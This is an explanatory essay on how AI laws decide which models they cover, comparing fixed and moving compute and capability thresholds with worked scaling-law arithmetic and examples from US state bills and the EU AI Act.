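# Defining Which AI Models a Law Covers: Capability Thresholds, the Moving Frontier and Scaling-Law Forecasts

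## How a law picks out AI models, and what scaling laws say

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually put their heaviest duties on a small group of the largest general-purpose models. These models can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, and their developers cannot list all their capabilities in advance. The most capable of them at any given time are known as the frontier. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used "covered models", which also works as a general term for models that meet a law's definition and so carry its duties.

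Each of these names needs a definition. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to report its training to a government, has no practical effect until people can tell which models it applies to. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when a law leaves this vague, cautious companies comply with rules that were never meant for them, others break rules they did not know applied, and the scope of the law ends up in litigation.

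Laws usually pick out AI models by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: measure some quantity, and give closer scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value. American law does this to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Risk does not jump at $250 billion, or at any particular size of AI model, so every threshold will miss some models that deserve scrutiny and catch some that don't. The debate is over which quantity and value keep those mistakes tolerable.

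### Knowing before training starts

Developers need to know early whether a law will cover their model. Training a frontier model typically takes two to six months, and by the end the company has already chosen its data and security arrangements. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require developers to handle training data in a particular way if they learn only after release that the law applies. Regulators also need notice so they can find staff and set up tests. Early notice matters most when a developer plans to let anyone download the model, because it is hard to add safeguards once thousands of people have copied it.

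Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the relevant condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, this is workable because developers allocate their computing resources up front and so can know before training ends whether the model will meet the condition. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute even earlier, before the main training run begins.

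*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sketches how early a developer can estimate a model's training compute, though companies vary a good deal. Three to twelve months before training starts, the developer knows roughly how large the model will be and the most computing power it could use. Trial runs firm up the estimate two to six weeks before the start. In the last days, the developer has committed the resources and can state the figure with confidence.

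A model's capabilities can't be tested until it is finished. If a law sets its threshold by capability instead of computing power, finding out whether it covers a model therefore means waiting months longer or relying on a forecast.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Anyone drafting a definition has to make two separate choices. The first is what to measure: the computing power used to train the model, or what the model can do as shown by tests. The second is whether the threshold stays at a stated value until someone amends it (a fixed definition) or moves automatically with the frontier (a relative one). All four combinations exist, at least as proposals, so a compute threshold can be relative and a capability threshold can be fixed.

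| | Fixed line | Line that moves with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Executive Order 14110, interim reporting test: more than 10^26 operations | An option set out by Erben and colleagues: one tenth of the largest known training run |
| **Capability** | Executive Order 14110, general definition: high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons | EU AI Act: capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models |

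The executive order fills two cells because it had two definitions, a broad one about dangerous tasks and a numerical compute threshold that would apply until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed criteria. (California's later SB 53 also uses a fixed compute threshold.) The AI Act is also mixed. The European Commission says its capability standard does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities", yet the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the standard. The Commission's power to update that number does not make the definition relative, because the number stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

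One clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 shows how easily the two choices are confused. It covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Although the clause was worded like a compute rule, its threshold was a level of performance fixed at 2024, so it would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as training methods improved. The final version of the bill replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

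### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet, measures the chip's speed.

For a language model two numbers give a good estimate. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. The other is D, the number of tokens in the training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Running a single token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

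C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one seventeenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The shortcut also works well for bigger models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Some newer designs use only part of the network for each token, and for these N should include only the parameters in use. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

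### Benchmarks

Capability has no natural unit, so it is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for years one of the most quoted benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25% out of a possible 100%, while Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

The floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scores make it hard to draw a trend. Models too weak for the tasks all score near the guessing rate, which hides any progress among them. Models that have mastered the tasks bunch together at the top, where the remaining differences may come down to a few badly worded questions. A score that covers the whole range must therefore be flat, then climb, then flatten again when plotted against training compute. Once the best models have mastered a benchmark, it can still show that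 a model has passed a set mark, but it can't provide the ranking of models beyond that mark that a relative definition requires.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. The best-known scaling laws measure performance by loss, a measure of error in predicting text that is smoother than benchmark scores. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

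Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each. Given plenty of data, it followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant fitted to the results. The equation gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%. Data and compute had their own power laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050, each valid as long as nothing else was the bottleneck. By the compute law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Because the improvement was regular, a developer could fit the line to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of a larger run before carrying it out.

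Those first formulas predict that a model's error will keep falling towards zero. Real text is never perfectly predictable, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten at some point. Their advice on how to use extra compute proved wrong sooner. They recommended putting most of it into larger models, so that a tenfold increase in compute would mean about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens.

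Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, many of them much larger, and traced part of the error to a training setting. Developers normally shrink the size of each adjustment as training goes on. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Once the schedule matched the length of the run, the best policy was to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The 2022 team summed up its results in a new formula:

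L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the training runs. A and B set the size of the two extra losses, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

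The budget rule follows from the formula. For a fixed C, D equals C/6N, so adding parameters means training on less data. The N that gives the lowest loss grows as C raised to the power β/(α+β). The fitted α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes in its derivation, so that power is close to one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. For Chinchilla the ratio was 20. If developers follow the rule, the part of the loss above E becomes a power law in C alone, which is much of the reason a single count of operations can be any guide to a model's quality.

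DeepMind tested the formula with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU. The result supported the formula, but it is awkward for legislators because the two models used practically the same amount of training compute, so no compute threshold could have separated them.

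Later researchers have been more guarded about what such formulas can do. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022 formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. But when the formula was fitted to small runs and used to predict the loss of larger ones, as a regulator would want to do, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is also no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model", since its slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

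### From loss to the law

None of the legal definitions above uses loss to decide which models are covered. Legislatures want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and they can't learn that from a forecast that the loss will fall from 2.0 to 1.9. Predicting a benchmark score from loss requires another fitted relationship, which has its own errors, and inferring real-world danger from the score requires judgement. Erben and colleagues judge that compute in the main training run tracks loss closely but correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks, though well enough for some prediction. They do not consider it a reliable guide to performance on any single task.

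Regulators and developers are still using such forecasts. A provider that wants to persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced should submit actual benchmark results or forecasts of them, "for example based on scaling analyses". METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets its threshold as a list of benchmark scores and commits the developer to working out scaling laws that predict how much compute its models would need to exceed those scores.

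Much of the disagreement over definitions comes down to three questions of fact. The first is whether compute still indicates capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as a trigger for further scrutiny, to be updated and combined with other measures. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, still considered it the best measure available before release, but judged that its link to capability had weakened as developers gained more from later stages of training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

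It is unclear whether capability can be measured well enough for a legal test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to create. But Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) have drafted a method for measuring capability for the EU in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*.

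A capability threshold can bind developers before training only if someone can predict the crossing point, the compute level or date at which a fitted curve reaches the chosen score. A fixed compute threshold doesn't require this forecast, since a developer can multiply N by D before training begins. If the forecast is wrong, a company either prepares for duties that never apply or trains a covered model without meeting them.

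## A fixed line in training compute

The case for a fixed compute threshold starts with how simple the calculation is, since multiplying parameters by tokens takes a few minutes. Heim and Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* in 2024. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues developed it for lawyers a year later in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim worked on both papers, and their arguments are largely the same.

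### Why count operations

People can agree on how many operations went into training a model even when they disagree about whether it is dangerous. No standard method for counting operations exists yet, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error in the count equals a little over two months of growth.

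Outsiders can also check the count. The company that supplies the chips knows how many a developer used and for how long, and it can confirm this to a regulator without revealing the developer's data or code. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need so many chips. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of them running at full speed for a year. Newer chips are much faster, but someone still has to house, power and pay for them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of being caught.

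Pistillo and colleagues argue that a high threshold has the advantage of leaving out universities, individual researchers and small companies without an explicit exemption, because compute is expensive. Transformer argues that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that plainly pose no such risk, and that many startups could not afford them.

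Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to dodge. A developer can stay under it by using less compute, but the resulting model will usually be weaker, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. This argument depends on the developer's methods staying the same. When methods improve, the same model takes less compute to train, and Heim and Koessler expected that to weaken the threshold gradually.

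These papers use the compute threshold to determine which models developers must report to a regulator and test, not to measure how dangerous a model is. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer owes. Heim and Koessler would let a law require some safeguards from the start, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want every such law to include a way of updating the threshold.

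Using the compute threshold only to decide which models must be tested addresses the complaint that many large models are harmless. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money on tests. This use does less to address the complaint that some models below the threshold are dangerous, because nobody is required to examine them.

### The 10^26 line in American law

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

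California's SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 figure again.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, says the count includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly because the scaling laws of the time described only that stage. They also pointed out that fine-tuning usually added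 only about 1% to the total, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times.

Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model above the compute line, or started to, is a "frontier developer", but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to "large" ones. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An analysis by the California Assembly records that legislators raised this figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. They also removed a power that would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions.

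New York's RAISE Act began with a more elaborate definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones (distillation) if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and the changes became law on March 27, 2026.

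According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act drops the cost test and the clause on distillation, and it replaces a test based on a developer's compute spending with California's $500 million revenue tier. Dropping the cost test makes the definition a little wider, because a developer can no longer avoid coverage by running 10^26 operations cheaply. But the act no longer covers distilled models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms, and this makes the definition narrower. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

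| Definition | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final text | More than 10^26, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Compute cost over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later training | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Signed September 2025 |
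| New York RAISE Act, original | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override SB 315 and the California and New York statutes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating the draft to lawmakers before it leaked in October 2026.

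### Efficiency, and how fast a fixed line loses its meaning

The researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature. She doubted that training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that any fixed number might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of a threshold, since a first filter can be useful without measuring risk precisely. They also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually. How long a fixed threshold remains useful therefore depends largely on how fast that link weakens.

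Most of the loosening comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation. Better model designs, cleaner data and better training settings raise it. Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on the same compute budget, was an early public example. Recent gains are harder to measure because the leading companies keep their training figures secret.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. More efficient training and bigger training runs both lower the loss, and nobody can separate the two causes without knowing how much compute went into each model, so these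 figures are not yet an estimate of efficiency.

In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. Nesov is an outsider who inferred this from published loss curves, so the estimate is weak evidence for a statute, but a multiplier of three is convenient for illustrating how steady progress would affect a fixed line.

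Suppose efficiency improves threefold every year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀/3 in a year, C₀/9 in two years and C₀/27 in three. It slips under a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀/T) / ln 3

years.

| Compute needed today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Slips under 10^26 | Slips under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | after 2.1 years | after 4.2 years |
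| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | after 1 year | after 3.1 years |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 | after 7.6 months | after 2.7 years |

If a model is trained today with twice the threshold compute, an equally capable successor would fall outside the law within eight months. Cutting the threshold tenfold would keep models of a given capability covered for another 2.1 years, whatever the starting threshold. That extension would be 3.3 years if efficiency only doubled each year, and one year if it improved tenfold each year.

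By the same calculation, a government would have had to lower the executive order's threshold to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by October 2026 to keep it at the capability level it represented in October 2023. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The table probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up, because it applies one rate of progress to runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs a great deal but small runs only a little. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real gains follow that pattern, the gains measured at the largest companies will exceed what a much smaller run can achieve.

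### Distillation and longer answers

Distillation poses a different problem, because the expensive training run has already happened and someone else may have paid for it. New York's original act set the cost floor for distilled models at $5 million, a twentieth of the floor for other models. The drafters chose that figure rather than measuring it, but it gives some idea of the savings they had in mind.

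The counting formula shows why a compute threshold misses these models. A small model with 20 billion parameters might learn from 10 trillion tokens generated by a model with 400 billion. Training the small model takes 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about one eightieth of the American threshold. Generating the text takes another 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The EU's Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the things to count, but the total for both is 9.2 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

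Counting the compute used to train the large model could push a distilled model's total over the line. Whether to count it is partly a question of fairness, since a hundred small models might all be distilled from the same large one. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem by explicitly covering distilled models, but New York dropped that provision in March.

A model can also gain ability after training by using more inference compute, the computation it does to produce an answer. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many, but its training compute stays the same.

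How much extra capability a model gains from reasoning at length is hard to isolate, because developers usually train it to reason that way first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but o3 later reached a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would not have revealed that difference. As Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems.

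The o3 example shows a weakness in a threshold that counts only pretraining, which Heim and Koessler recommended. Their paper cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. SB 53 has less of this problem because it counts reinforcement learning as part of training, but it cannot count the compute used when a customer lets the finished model think for an hour.

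Transformer suggested in 2024 that laws could also count inference compute. It's hard to see how, since a model may spend a second on one question and hours on another, so it has no single figure to compare with a threshold. The AI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's *AI #172*, made a more workable proposal in June 2026. He wants AI companies' safety policies to account for inference compute when determining whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and he wants testers to estimate a model's capabilities at several levels of inference compute. This would measure its effect properly, but only once there is a model to test.

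### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, most people debating these numbers assumed that the best models were far above 10^26 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some used much less. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of finding them.

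McCandlish also warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can, on its own, miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

There was an earlier hint of this in March 2025, when Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In the same note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that future models would be much bigger. Some may be, but according to McCandlish, most of those released in 2026 were still under the line.

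McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. "Most" also allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest releases, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If they did, training compute still distinguishes the very best models, and the statement is more a reason to doubt the 10^26 figure than to doubt compute thresholds in general. Anthropic would also remain a frontier developer under SB 53 because of those few models, but duties that attach to individual models would still miss the others.

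The count is also uncertain. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that it includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so leaving those out can't explain the low figure. It is unclear whether the count includes compute spent on larger models that helped train smaller ones, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic made at least one Claude model partly by distillation from a larger one. Arithmetic precision matters too, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones and the statutes count each as one operation. The statement covers only models that Anthropic has released, not those it keeps for its own use or any made by a competitor.

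Even with those gaps, this is the best direct evidence so far that a 10^26 line misses models at or near the frontier. In 2024, Transformer wrote that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and recommended a threshold above GPT-4 and below the next generation of models. Hooker's warning that a fixed number would date quickly has held up better than that advice. The disclosure also bears on the claim that outsiders can check compute. A regulator with access to a chip supplier's records might have known the true figures, but other outsiders had to guess, and their guesses were too high.

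### Lowering the line

Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025 and, according to McCandlish, regarded 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold. Its policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

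McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. If it is right, more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. This greater effect on Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals.

Sacks dismissed it anyway. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October, when Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress with a 10^25 line, he said that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he argued that only large companies can absorb the cost of compliance, so a rule meant for the frontier would end up protecting the companies already there.

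He has a point if compute is the only test. By the arithmetic above, 10^25 operations is about a year's work for 1,000 A100 chips at full speed, and a well-funded startup could manage that on newer hardware. The money test in the June framework addresses his point, because a startup with modest revenue and a research budget under $1 billion stays outside the law however much compute it uses for training.

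Heim, Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI valued the compute threshold partly because it spared small developers without a separate exemption. Once revenue and spending tests exempt those developers instead, legislators can set the compute line low enough to allow for several years of better algorithms, and a line set too low would mainly burden companies with the money to run some unnecessary tests. A small company with a very capable model could still be exempt. The revenue tests in California and New York would also exempt a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing to sell, though Anthropic's spending test would cover it.

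Earlier defenders of compute thresholds anticipated much of this. Heim and Koessler listed better algorithms as a reason to lower the line over time, and evidence that models of a given size are safe, or falling prices that bring in more companies with few resources, as reasons to raise it. They also wanted capability tests to determine what each covered model required, which limits the harm from covering too many models. But tests can't make up for a line that is too high, because models below it wouldn't be tested.

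Someone also needs the power to move the line. California's legislators removed that power from the Attorney General, and Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft bill for leaving almost any strengthening of its rules to Congress. The annual review in the June framework would be quicker, but at a threefold yearly gain, a line that was right at one review would be three times too high by the next.

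## A definition that moves with the most capable models

An annual review can only correct a compute threshold that is already out of date. A relative definition ties the threshold to the frontier, so the threshold rises automatically whenever the frontier does.

The case for a moving definition begins with the demanding duties on developers of covered models, who have to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties are reasonable for a company whose model can do things no earlier model could, since nobody knows yet how people will misuse it, but they are harder to justify for a model that the public has used for two years without serious harm. The August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, calls covering too many models a "compliance tax" on developers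 whose products pose no catastrophic risk. It recommends that a US federal body write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly, which is closer to frequent amendment than to a definition that adjusts automatically.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training budgets grow. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses 4.6-fold annual growth in the largest training run as its central assumption. The first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 and trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. If the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would reach about 10^28 two years later. A developer could then use a hundredth of that compute and still fall under the American laws, or a thousandth and fall under the European presumption.

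As algorithms improve, capable models can fall below a fixed threshold, so the threshold can cover a large but mediocre model and miss a small but excellent one.

### How the EU AI Act combines the two

Unlike the American state laws, the EU AI Act explicitly compares models with the most advanced ones. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

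The definition leaves unclear how close to the top a model has to be. Taken literally, "match or exceed" might cover only the joint leaders. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models read it more broadly. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the code assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties. The Act doesn't specify a number of models, a distance from the leader or a list of benchmarks, though the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a scoring method.

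For now, the presumption in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, set at 10^25 operations, mostly determines how models are classified. Recital 111 describes this as an "initial threshold" and treats compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability.

A company that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it.

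The company can use the same notice to argue that its model will not be among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools in addition to benchmark scores. The Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a company just over that threshold has an easier case than one at ten times the threshold. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers the risk present even if safeguards reduce it.

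The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the company objects. If the Commission accepts the objection, they end when it informs the company. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission shows the company a draft and lets it respond. After an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the criteria are qualitative and leave the Commission broad discretion over what counts as "the most advanced models". A company deciding whether to train a model therefore has to guess whether it could rebut the presumption, although it can calculate whether the presumption will apply.

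Suppose another company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it performs as well as the best in the world. The model belongs in the systemic-risk class under the wording of Article 51, because it has the capabilities. But until the European Commission adopts further criteria, it considers that providers must notify only if their model meets the compute presumption or a similar compute rule for heavily modified versions of covered models. On that reading, this company does not have to notify the Commission, so someone else has to notice the model.

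In such cases, the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, weighing the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. A question-and-answer document from the Commission also lists evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. Some of these criteria measure reach, so a widely used model might qualify without being among the most capable.

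Under Article 52, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. A model covered through the compute presumption has no equivalent way to leave the category once better models overtake it, and its training compute will never shrink. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, will be three years old by then.

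In practice, the compute number determines which providers notify the Commission, and the comparison with the frontier matters mainly when a provider objects or the Commission looks for models itself. The chairs of the code warned that the presumption could soon apply to hundreds of models. They asked for changes to the number and a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

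Whether the Commission finds efficient models below the threshold now depends partly on how it uses its new powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models for evaluation, and to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

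### Measuring the distance in time

One way to make "most advanced" more precise is to specify how many months a model may be behind the leader. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by AI companies, does this to decide who can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

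To apply this definition, one checks whether a new model outperforms the best model that people have widely used for a year or more. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. That is a sensible aim for a membership rule, but a legislature that wanted to put heavy duties on very few companies might prefer a shorter period.

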